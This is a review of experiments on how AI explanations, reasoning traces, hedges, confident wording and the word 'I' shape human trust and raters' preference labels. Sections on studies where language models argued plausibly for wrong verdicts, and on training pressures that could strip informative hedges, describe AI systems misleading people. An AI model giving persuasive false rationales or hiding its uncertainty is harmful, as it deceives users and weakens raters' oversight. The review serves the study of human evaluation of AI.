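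In *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1985), Valerie Folkes repeated the copying-machine experiment with some changes and got a different result. In the first of four studies, with 82 people, fewer gave way to someone who said "because I don't want to wait" than to someone who said "because I feel really sick". Both have the form of a reason, so people must have taken in the difference in meaning. In two more studies, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait also did worse than the requests Langer and colleagues had used. Samples of this size can't rule out that empty reasons sometimes work, but the results suggest that a bad reason can be worse than an empty one. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

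Letting someone use a copying machine is also quite different from judging an answer, because accepting an answer means accepting that something is true. A person who gives way to a stranger doesn't have to believe anything, and may just be responding to politeness or guessing that the stranger has some need. It is also unclear which column of the table applies to raters. Judging answers is their job, which should make them think, but a mistake in any single comparison has almost no consequences for them.

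### Empty explanations from machines

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the idea in software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Another ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read how the app used a person's details to calculate calorie needs, and how certain it was of each recommendation.

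On most questions about trust, the typical answer was 3 out of 5 without explanations and 4 with either kind. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, while four people in each of the other groups did.

This is weak evidence because each group had only ten people. If the wording made no difference and four of the 20 people were going to choose salad anyway, all four would end up in the same group about 9% of the time. The placebic wording also had some content. People read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it, and the four who chose salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise rather than to the form of the sentence.

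In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test that measured what people learned as well as what they thought. They split 189 Americans into three equal groups and asked them to choose the best age for people in made-up cases to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. In ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. One group saw only the answer. The second also read placebic explanations, such as that filing at 70 produces the most benefits for this individual. The third also read explanations the researchers call actionable, such as that this person has a long lifespan and should file later to get higher monthly payments. All three groups then did ten new cases without help.

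In the new cases, people who had read actionable explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for placebic explanations and 2.87 for none. The difference between the two kinds of explanation was statistically significant. Yet people were equally satisfied with the AI agent whichever kind it gave them, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. A developer who measured only satisfaction would not have learned which explanations taught people something.

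However, the placebic explanations didn't make people more satisfied with the practice section than no explanations did, although Shymanski and colleagues had predicted they would. People rated the actionable explanations as somewhat more helpful, but the difference could have been due to chance. The agent's answers were always right, so this experiment can't show whether an empty explanation leads people to accept a wrong answer.

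Other experiments have had mixed results on whether empty explanations persuade people. Shymanski and colleagues cite one in which such explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when people thought a machine had. Liu's result is consistent with people attributing reasons to humans more readily than to machines.

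A weak explanation can even reduce people's trust in a system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans. For *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's suggestion when it came with a bogus explanation, one that sounded plausible but wasn't faithful. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never increased people's reported trust, and it lowered their trust in the most accurate classifier, which was right 97% of the time.

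These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that any reason is enough, even a bad one. One likely explanation is that a bad reason gives people something to criticize, which an answer without a reason doesn't.

### Explanations that argue for a wrong answer

A specific, sensible-looking reason for a wrong answer is a harder problem for raters than an empty one.

*Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which 300 people judged ten statements about health on a scale from −10 (surely incorrect) to 10 (surely correct). They then saw an AI system's verdict, which was wrong for half of the statements, and judged again. One group saw only the verdict. A second group also saw an implausible explanation, which was vague, was irrelevant (a remark about cats when the statement was about humans) or supported the opposite conclusion. The third group also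 saw a plausible explanation written by ChatGPT.

The verdict alone had a large effect, moving 43% to 67% of people toward it, depending on the statement. With an implausible explanation, the range was 41% to 79%, and Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that bad explanations were about as persuasive as none. Plausible explanations were more persuasive on average, with a range of 49% to 89%.

Plausible explanations also misled people more than implausible ones. For three of the five statements that received a wrong verdict, people's average judgment was initially on the right side. It stayed there for all three when people saw only the verdict. Implausible explanations moved it to the wrong side for one statement, and plausible explanations did so for all three. So the content of an explanation mattered because it affected how plausible the explanation sounded, and ChatGPT could write a plausible-sounding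 explanation for either verdict.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, ran a similar experiment with news headlines. They had 589 people rate 20 headlines each from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), showed them feedback from an AI system, and let them change their ratings. About half saw only a verdict, while the others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, a much older language model. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

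They also found that explanations for wrong verdicts changed people's ratings more than explanations for right ones did. A right verdict may often agree with what someone already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to move, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that false explanations are more convincing.

Danry and colleagues' most informative result for raters concerns logical validity. They called an explanation logically valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict was true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive health organization, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3's explanation for calling the headline true was that the organization was launching a national bus tour. This explanation is invalid because the organization could launch a tour without announcing an event by that name.

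When the logic was invalid, people believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points (p = .02). One sentence in an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), calls this an increase, but the reported number is negative and the heading above it describes a decrease. The abstract of the published version also states that people found invalid explanations less credible. Invalid logic gave no detectable protection when the AI system called true headlines false.

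The reduction of 0.35 points is about as large as the 0.32 points that an explanation added on average. This suggests that a badly argued explanation for a false headline did little more than the verdict alone would have done, which is close to what Sergeeva and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from separate analyses. Danry and colleagues also sorted existing GPT-3 explanations by validity instead of taking valid ones and breaking their logic, so with only 28 headlines, the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in other ways that affected their believability.

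### Full rationales and reasoning traces

Chatbots now often show much more than a sentence of explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this helps people who can follow an argument but can't solve the problem themselves. They gave high school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the Indian Institutes of Technology entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Each participant saw four problems with right answers and four with wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong.

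Palod and colleagues assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the problem and the answer. Another also saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of the trace, similar to what the largest AI companies show their users. The fourth group saw a one-sided explanation of why the answer was right, and the fifth saw a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against the answer. A different model had written both kinds of explanation afterward.

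Palod and colleagues define false trust as the proportion of accepted answers that are actually wrong:

False trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

Since half of the answers were wrong, someone who accepted them at random would have a false trust score of about 50%. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw no explanation. This result fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations create false trust. It occurred because the measure also depends on how many right answers people accept. If an explanation leads people to accept a few more wrong answers and many more right ones, false trust goes down.

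For someone overseeing a model, it is more useful to know what share of the wrong answers people accepted. This is the share of all answers that people accepted, multiplied by false trust and divided by the share of answers that were wrong, which is one half. With the answer alone, people accepted 57.3% of answers:

0.573 × 0.473 / 0.5 ≈ 0.54

The same calculation for the other conditions gives the middle column below.

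| What people saw | False trust | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 47.3% | 54% | 60% |
| One-sided explanation | 43.9% | 58% | 74% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 51% | 66% |
| Full trace | 41.9% | 54% | 75% |
| Two-sided explanation | 40.9% | 47% | 68% |

(Another table in the paper implies 53% for the answer alone and 55% for the full trace, but the difference is trivial.)

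People accepted the most wrong answers with a one-sided explanation and the fewest with a two-sided one. With the full trace, they accepted almost the same share of wrong answers as with the answer alone, but many more of the right ones. Palod and colleagues write that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but from their figures, the full trace appears to have helped just as much. In both conditions, the share of right answers that people accepted was 21 percentage points higher than the share of wrong ones, compared with 6 points for the answer alone.

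Samples this small support few firm conclusions. Each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of around 7 points, and more if some participants tended to accept everything. Chance could easily explain both the 4-point difference between the answer alone and the one-sided explanation and the 7-point advantage of the two-sided explanation. The clearest effect is the benefit of showing the full trace, which increased acceptance of right answers by 15 points, just over two standard errors.

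Another question in the study comes closer to measuring reason attribution. After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations but only 56.5% of the full traces. Yet the one-sided explanations had no part in producing the answers, because a different model wrote them afterward. R1 wrote the traces while working toward its answers. People seem to have taken a tidy argument for an answer as an account of where the answer came from. They may also have been answering an easier question, such as whether the text was clear, since a raw trace can be long and tiring to read.

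Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgments were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56%) than when they didn't (67%). Convincing traces may have led people to accept wrong answers, but people may also have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

A larger experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gives better evidence that explanations increase over-reliance. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer questions. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT could give, "the more I would be able to rely on it". The researchers then had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a made-up AI called Theta. Each person saw right and wrong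 answers, with and without an explanation, and with and without links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong, though an explanation mostly just adds more claims. Sources, which give people somewhere to check a claim, also increased reliance on right answers, but by less, and they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

When a response included an explanation, sources or both, people also felt more confident, thought the answer was better justified, and were less likely to ask a follow-up question. The higher score for justification may be reasonable, because an explanation usually offers some justification. The drop in follow-up questions is more worrying, because they are an easy way to discover that an answer is wrong.

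### What people prefer in a rationale

Most of these experiments measured belief or reliance rather than preference. *Trust Me on This* (2026) describes an experiment closer to a rater's task. Participants saw two answers to the same query, one objectively better than the other, and the researchers measured how explanations changed which answer participants found trustworthy. Participants' judgments did not always match the quality of the answers.

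*Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) analyzed existing preference labels. Some came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two models, and covered 1,367 questions about mathematics and logic. Others came from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. Three language models scored the rationales on 12 qualities, and three of the researchers also scored a sample. Li and colleagues then trained a program to predict people's choices from these scores and measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

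Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. Li and colleagues define plausibility as whether a rationale "sounds right", whether or not it is true. When GPT-4o did the scoring, plausibility was the strongest predictor in both sets of labels, ahead of correctness. Faithfulness was among the top five qualities in only one of eight analyses, which makes sense because a reader can't see how a model produced its answer.

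People tend to prefer correct reasoning, but correct reasoning usually sounds right too, so predictions of this kind can't establish which quality they were responding to. Most of the correctness scores also came from language models, which may themselves have mistaken plausible reasoning for correct reasoning. The experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues is more informative because ChatGPT argued for false conclusions as well as true ones, and its plausible but incorrect arguments changed many people's minds.

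### Which flaws readers catch

People may prefer a complete rationale, but they aren't good at noticing when a step is missing. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one social situation, presented as a picture and a short text, with an AI model's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable and a step-by-step rationale. Some rationales were clean, but the researchers had altered others by leaving out an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

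| Rationale | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invention | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The figure of 39.4% probably overstates how many people noticed the omission, because some people report an error even when there isn't one. If people who missed the omission still reported an error 15.5% of the time, the same rate as for clean rationales, then only about 28% noticed it. The same correction gives 63% for contradictions and 60% for inventions.

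Park and colleagues also asked about errors directly, whereas a rater comparing two answers might never think to look for one. Some of the omissions may have been harmless, though. The researchers point out that readers may have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Malle observed that listeners routinely fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid, and a reader who fills in the missing step won't notice that the model left it out.

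People who missed an error in a rationale trusted the system about as much as if there had been none. When the rationale was flawed, average trust was 3.12 among people who didn't report an error and 1.99 among those who did, compared with 3.23 for rationales without errors. Of the people shown a rationale with an omission, 27.5% both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, compared with 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for inventions. Missing the error may not have caused the trust, since people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the rationale less critically.

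The researchers also varied the tone of the rationales, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged versions and "definitely" and "obviously" in confident ones. People reported an error in 50.4% of hedged rationales, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. Confident wording therefore seems to make people less critical without increasing their trust, so measuring trust alone would have missed this effect.

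The three percentages for tone average 46%, while those for the three kinds of flawed rationale average 58%, so the figures for tone appear to include clean rationales. Part of the effect of a confident tone may therefore be that people were less inclined to report *any* error, including ones that weren't there. But Park and colleagues report that the effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that people also missed more real errors.

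When Park and colleagues had an AI judge examine step-by-step explanations from six models, it found more omissions than contradictions or inventions. In the altered rationales, the models caught only 30% to 68% of omissions, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions. A prompt that targeted omissions raised their detection to 90%, but it also produced false alarms on half of the clean rationales.

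Readers can catch a contradiction more easily because both halves are in the text. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was inconsistent than when it was consistent or absent. Only 3 of their 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent, and the inconsistencies had arisen naturally, so those three questions may have been unusual in other ways. But Park and colleagues inserted contradictions deliberately and also found lower agreement and trust.

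Danry and colleagues' result shows that people can sometimes notice a gap in an argument too. A bus tour and an "Abort-a-Palooza" are plainly different, so a reader can see that one doesn't establish the other. Gaps are harder to see when the reason and the conclusion seem related.

The content of an explanation therefore makes the most difference when its faults are visible in the text. Suppose a model wrongly answers that there is normally a fee for calling an ambulance in Japan, "because ambulances carry trained staff and expensive equipment". The reason is true and relevant, and nothing else in the answer contradicts it, but it gives no evidence that the patient pays. A rater can discover that only by wondering who else might pay, or by looking up the rule.

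## Hedges, confident wording and first-person language

Suppose the wrong answer about ambulances in Japan begins with "I'm not sure, but" and then mentions a fee. The opening words describe the answer rather than ambulances, and a rater has to decide how to interpret them.

### Two readings of a hedge

Raters can take a chatbot's "I'm not sure" as a sign of care or of ignorance, just as they might with a person. Seeing care is a form of reason attribution, because it credits the system with having weighed the evidence for its answer and found it incomplete. Raters who see ignorance give the system no such credit, but they assume that a speaker who knew the answer would simply give it. This makes an answer without a hedge look well founded by comparison.

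Whether people read a hedge as care or as ignorance, they should rely less on the hedged claim, because even a careful speaker's doubts are a good reason to check. The two readings predict different ratings, however. If raters see care, a hedged answer should score about as well as an unhedged one with the same content, and better if the content turns out to be wrong. If they see ignorance, the hedged answer should score lower whether or not the content is right. An experiment that measures only reliance therefore can't show which reading people adopted.

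### Errors in assertive text

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording makes raters less likely to notice errors. The models it used are long out of date, but the raters' task was much like today's.

Hosking and colleagues first had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error. A separate group gave each text an overall quality score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while false statements lowered it much less. The researchers also included some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. These deserved low marks for relevance, but raters also marked them down for accuracy, even though the instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick opinion of the whole answer and let it influence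 their judgment of each part, which would be a halo effect.

In the main experiment, the researchers varied the tone by adding an instruction that raters couldn't see. One instruction told the model to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". A third asked for simple language and a fourth for complex language, while a baseline had no added instruction. Five models wrote 1,500 outputs in all. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the outputs, another checked them for seven kinds of error, and a third rated their assertiveness and complexity.

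A change of tone might also change how many errors a model really makes, so the researchers checked 300 of the outputs themselves. These are the shares of outputs in which each group found a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
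| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowdworkers found fewer. The drop in errors found by crowdworkers is the more certain result. Their figures for the cautious and assertive tones differ by 5 points, with a standard error of about 2. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs per tone, so their difference of 12 points has a standard error of about 7. The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors the crowdworkers caught, because the two groups may have flagged different outputs. The researchers also weren't neutral judges, since they had written the instructions and could probably recognize the tone.

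The crowdworkers were supposed to look up facts on Google or Wikipedia, but they spent hardly enough time on each pair of outputs to check one claim. They earned 60 pence per pair, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which works out to less than three minutes per pair.

Tone also affected how often raters reported errors they could find without leaving the page, so lack of time to look things up can't be the whole explanation. The researchers judged that 19.3% of assertive outputs misrepresented something in the prompt, but the crowdworkers reported this in only 2.6%. For cautious outputs, the figures were closer: 14.6% and 8.5%. The crowdworkers also missed most of the repetition in assertive outputs, reporting it in 1.2% when the researchers found it in 10.5%. Complex language had no comparable effect on factual errors, which crowdworkers reported in 4.4% of complex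 outputs and 5.1% of simple ones.

Park and colleagues later saw a milder version of this, with people reporting fewer errors in confidently worded rationales.

Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an output seemed and its quality score, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. As they point out, good answers may come across as more assertive, so the correlation doesn't by itself show that raters reward assertiveness. The wording of the question makes this explanation more likely. Raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one. Assertive outputs also tended to seem more complex, and complexity correlated with quality at 0.53.

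Comparing the instructions avoids some of these problems, because the researchers chose the tone themselves. Outputs with the assertive instruction scored slightly higher than the baseline, and cautious ones scored lowest. This fits the ignorance reading, but the cautious instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. It raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made answers shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction disclaimed any real knowledge of the subject and described how to make ordinary gin. Raters would have reason to give that answer a low score for being useless, whatever they think of hedges.

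### Hedges, reliance and preference labels

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording separately from content. They asked 25 people in the United States for the capitals of little-known countries such as Palau. An AI agent called Marvin offered help, but participants saw only the start of its answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Perhaps it's". They then chose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later.

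Participants relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up the answer after about 90% of hedges. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" about as often as on confident ones, so people seem to treat an answer as certain unless something in it suggests otherwise. These percentages are probably close to the largest effect that wording can have, because participants had no other information to judge by. They are also consistent with both readings of a hedge.

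The researchers then tested whether people can learn how well a system's hedges predict its errors. Three new groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each, with feedback after every one. Participants gained a point for relying on a right answer from the system, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored nothing for looking the answer up. In the group where the system always worded right answers confidently and hedged wrong ones, participants made the better choice 97% of the time.

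In another group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20 questions, and participants relied on wrong, confident answers 73% of the time. Marvin's wording was dependable for the remaining 30 questions, but participants still made the better choice only 86% of the time. Hedging on five right answers did no lasting harm, since participants in that group reached 98% once the wording became dependable. The researchers dropped the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to exclude careless ones, so people in general may learn less well. A rater who never finds out which answers were right can't learn this way.

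A hedge's effect also depends on how confident the system usually sounds. *REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar game with 50 people per experiment and found that people relied less on a moderately confident phrase such as "I believe it's" when the system usually sounded certain than when it usually sounded unsure. People seem to compare a phrase with the system's usual way of talking, so a single scale from "perhaps" to "certainly" can't predict how they will respond.

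None of this establishes how raters score hedges. For that, *Relying on the Unreliable* includes an analysis of four data sets that developers had used to train a reward model:

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Explicit claim of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that annotators are biased against uncertainty but not in favor of certainty. Both hedges and claims of certainty were slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, annotators chose plain texts about 9% more often than texts that claimed certainty, and hedged texts about 9% less often than plain ones. The evidence that annotators especially dislike hedges comes mainly from comparisons between hedged texts and texts that claimed certainty, in which they chose the hedged texts 8% less often.

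This is reasonably consistent with the results from Hosking and colleagues, because text can be assertive without any claim of certainty. Their example of an assertive answer about sloe gin opens with "Sure!" and states the recipe as plain fact. Raters may accept that tone but find "I'm 100% certain" a little odd.

However, the labels don't show that the hedges *caused* the rejections, because the analysis didn't control for whether the answers were correct. If models hedge more when they are wrong, raters who ignore hedges but notice some errors will still reject hedged answers more often. Also, one of the four data sets is synthetic, so its labels may not all reflect human choices. Isolating the effect of hedging would require pairs of answers that make the same claim and differ only in the hedge.

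### Whether a model's hedges carry information

Marking down hedges does real damage only if they help people judge which answers to rely on. Suppose a model answers 600 out of 1,000 questions correctly and hedges on 120 of its right answers and 240 of its wrong ones. Only a third of the hedged answers are right, compared with three quarters of the others. Under the scoring in the Marvin game, someone who relies on every answer gets 600 − 400 = 200 points, while someone who relies only on unhedged answers gets 480 − 160 = 320.

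Suppose the model hedges at random, on 40% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Relying only on unhedged answers earns 360 − 240 = 120 points, so people would do better to ignore the hedges.

This makes informative hedges a problem for preference labels. If a hedged answer and an unhedged one contradict each other, a rater who can't check either is right to choose the unhedged one. But the resulting label also rewards the absence of a hedge. If training teaches the model to stop hedging, its answers won't become more accurate, and its users' scores will fall from 320 points to 200. The rater's sensible choice between two answers would then have made the model less useful. If the hedges were random, users would lose nothing when they were removed.

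In 2023, hedges gave some information about whether a model's answer was right, at least when prompts asked for them. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models were right in 53% of answers with confident wording and 32% of answers with hedges. Raters who ignored the difference would have missed a useful sign of accuracy, although 53% is too low to justify confident wording.

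By 2025, models were more accurate, but hedges in their ordinary answers were often a poor guide. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had people score hedged sentences from 0 to 100 for confidence. They trained a small program to predict such scores, then used it to score models' answers to factual questions. Their main measure of whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer sounds more confident than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. These are some of the scores on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions:

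| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt to hedge when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording gave no indication of whether its answer was right. Asking Claude Sonnet 4 to hedge made its wording a much better guide, which suggests that the model had usable information about its own reliability that its ordinary answers left out. The researchers counted a refusal as zero confidence, so each score partly reflects when the model declined to answer, not only how it worded its answers.

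The usefulness of a hedge also varies with the subject. GPT-5 mini scored 0.76 on SimpleQA with an ordinary prompt, but only 0.54 and 0.57 on two other question sets. A rater who had learned to trust its hedges on the hardest questions would have been misled on easier ones.

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether models use each hedge consistently, even if a word like "perhaps" indicates a different level of confidence than it does when people use it. They gave 13 models questions from 11 data sets, with instructions to hedge when uncertain. To estimate a model's confidence in a statement, they generated more answers to the same question and measured how many did not contradict it. They averaged these figures over all the statements in which the model used a given phrase, such as "I think".

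Within one type of task, a phrase's average confidence predicted fairly well how confident the model would be the next time it used the phrase. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.26 when Liu and Cohan applied averages from one task to a different task. Gemini 3.1 Pro used hedges more consistently, with errors of 0.08 within a task and 0.12 across tasks, but its phrases had similar averages, so its choice of phrase conveyed little about its confidence.

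Most of the information came from whether a model hedged at all. Gemini 2.5 Flash's phrases, for example, ranked in much the same order from task to task, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a hedge. Across models, wrong answers tended to come with lower-confidence phrases, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy. But consistency is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

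Human readers lose some of this information too. Tao and colleagues note that someone could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence or 70%. A rater can sensibly treat a hedge as a rough warning, particularly when the prompt asked for one, but would be wrong to read much into the difference between "probably" and "I think". Raters also need to know which model and prompt produced the answers, which a plain comparison of two texts doesn't show.

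### The word "I"

The evidence that "I" affects people's judgments is much weaker than the evidence that confident wording does. The experiments that come closest to isolating the effect of "I" have found small effects in different directions, or none.

The most encouraging evidence on over-reliance comes from a preregistered experiment on first-person hedges. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional search engine built on a language model. Some of its answers had a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others had an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but".

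First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it, and their own answers became more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that accuracy improved because people relied less on the system's wrong answers, although some over-reliance remained. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant.

This doesn't show that the pronoun made the difference, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not even when the gap between them could easily be due to chance. The two hedges also differ in meaning. "I'm not sure" expresses the speaker's own doubt, so someone else may know, while "It's not clear" suggests that the question itself is unsettled, so looking elsewhere might not help. People may have responded to that distinction rather than to the sense that someone was talking to them.

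If the word "I" had an effect in this experiment, it made people less willing to accept an answer, whereas critics of human-like chatbots usually worry that it makes people more willing. Reason attribution could still have played a part, because people may have taken "I'm not sure" as a report from a system that had examined its own evidence. But they would also have agreed less if they had simply treated the phrase as a warning.

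Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, cites the experiment and presents first-person hedges as a possible way to reduce over-reliance. It adds that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with a system's actual users.

In a larger experiment, *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated chatbot. Every answer opened with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found" and was otherwise identical. About half the participants also heard a computer-generated voice read the answers. All participants rated how accurate each answer was, how risky it would be to rely on it if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how trustworthy and humanlike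 the system was.

Using "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings. It raised the rated accuracy of answers about medication and lowered their rated risk, which Cohn and colleagues emphasize, but it did the reverse for answers about careers. They suggest that "I" may have made the system sound like an expert on drugs but made its career advice sound like opinion. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Their analysis also measured the effect in each topic against the average across all five, so a rise in one topic had to come with a fall in at least one other. The opposite results for medication and careers are therefore not two independent findings.

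The lack of an overall effect isn't conclusive either. Participants read the same opening 20 times and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have stopped noticing it. The voice, which continued throughout each answer, raised ratings of both accuracy and human-likeness. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same two variations on 1,530 American adults from four generations. The voice again had a consistent effect, and "I" had no general one. The youngest adults rated the system lower on accuracy and trust, but neither cue affected one generation more than another.

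### Human-like wording in general

A single "I" in a fixed opening is also very mild human-like language. Chatbots apologize, offer opinions and say they are happy to help. In *Dehumanizing Machines*, Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) showed 350 people samples of chatbot text and asked what made them seem human. Two people judged each sample, and at least one of them saw something humanlike in about 80% of the samples. In 40%, at least one thought the text suggested cognitive abilities, such as thinking or making decisions, the category closest to reason attribution.

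These features are hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues point out that "I'm sorry" suggests emotion, empathy and a sense of self at once. Of 11 papers that suggested changes to a system's output to make it sound less human, only five tested whether the changes worked.

Greetings provide a modest test of friendlier wording. In the REL-A.I. trivia game, Zhou and colleagues compared an agent that sometimes opened with a greeting with one that didn't. Greetings made the agent seem much warmer (up 33%) and somewhat more competent (up 8%), but increased reliance by only 1.7% on average. The word "I" doesn't seem to have caused the increase. "Thank you for the question!", the only greeting without it, raised reliance by 1.1%, while "I'm here to help" had no clear effect. "I can assist you with that" made the agent seem *less* human but still raised reliance by 1.7%. Perceived competence predicted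 people's reliance better than perceived humanness did.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found a similar difference between seeming human and seeming trustworthy. They instructed a chatbot to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, talked with the versions and rated them on seven-point scales. Moving from the least to the most warmth raised perceived human-likeness by 1.3 points but trust by only 0.6. The same change in competence raised trust by 2.3 points and had no clear effect on human-likeness.

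Another 57 people talked with versions that varied in empathy. Responses that showed an understanding of the user's state of mind raised trust by about half a point, while responses that expressed shared feelings made the chatbot seem more human but didn't raise trust. This fits the idea that people trust a chatbot more for its apparent thinking than for its apparent feelings. But competent and understanding responses may also have been better responses, and the experiment changed whole conversations, so it can't isolate the effect of any one phrase.

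How other people describe AI seems to matter even less, at least in the short term. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 people before and after they read about AI. Some read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read about "the mechanisms behind them". This difference in wording had little or no effect on their views, such as whether AI is responsible for harm or could replace doctors. A text about the dangers of AI did change people's views, so the survey could detect a change. Because participants read descriptions of AI rather than answers from it, the result is more relevant to how developers brief raters than to the texts raters judge.

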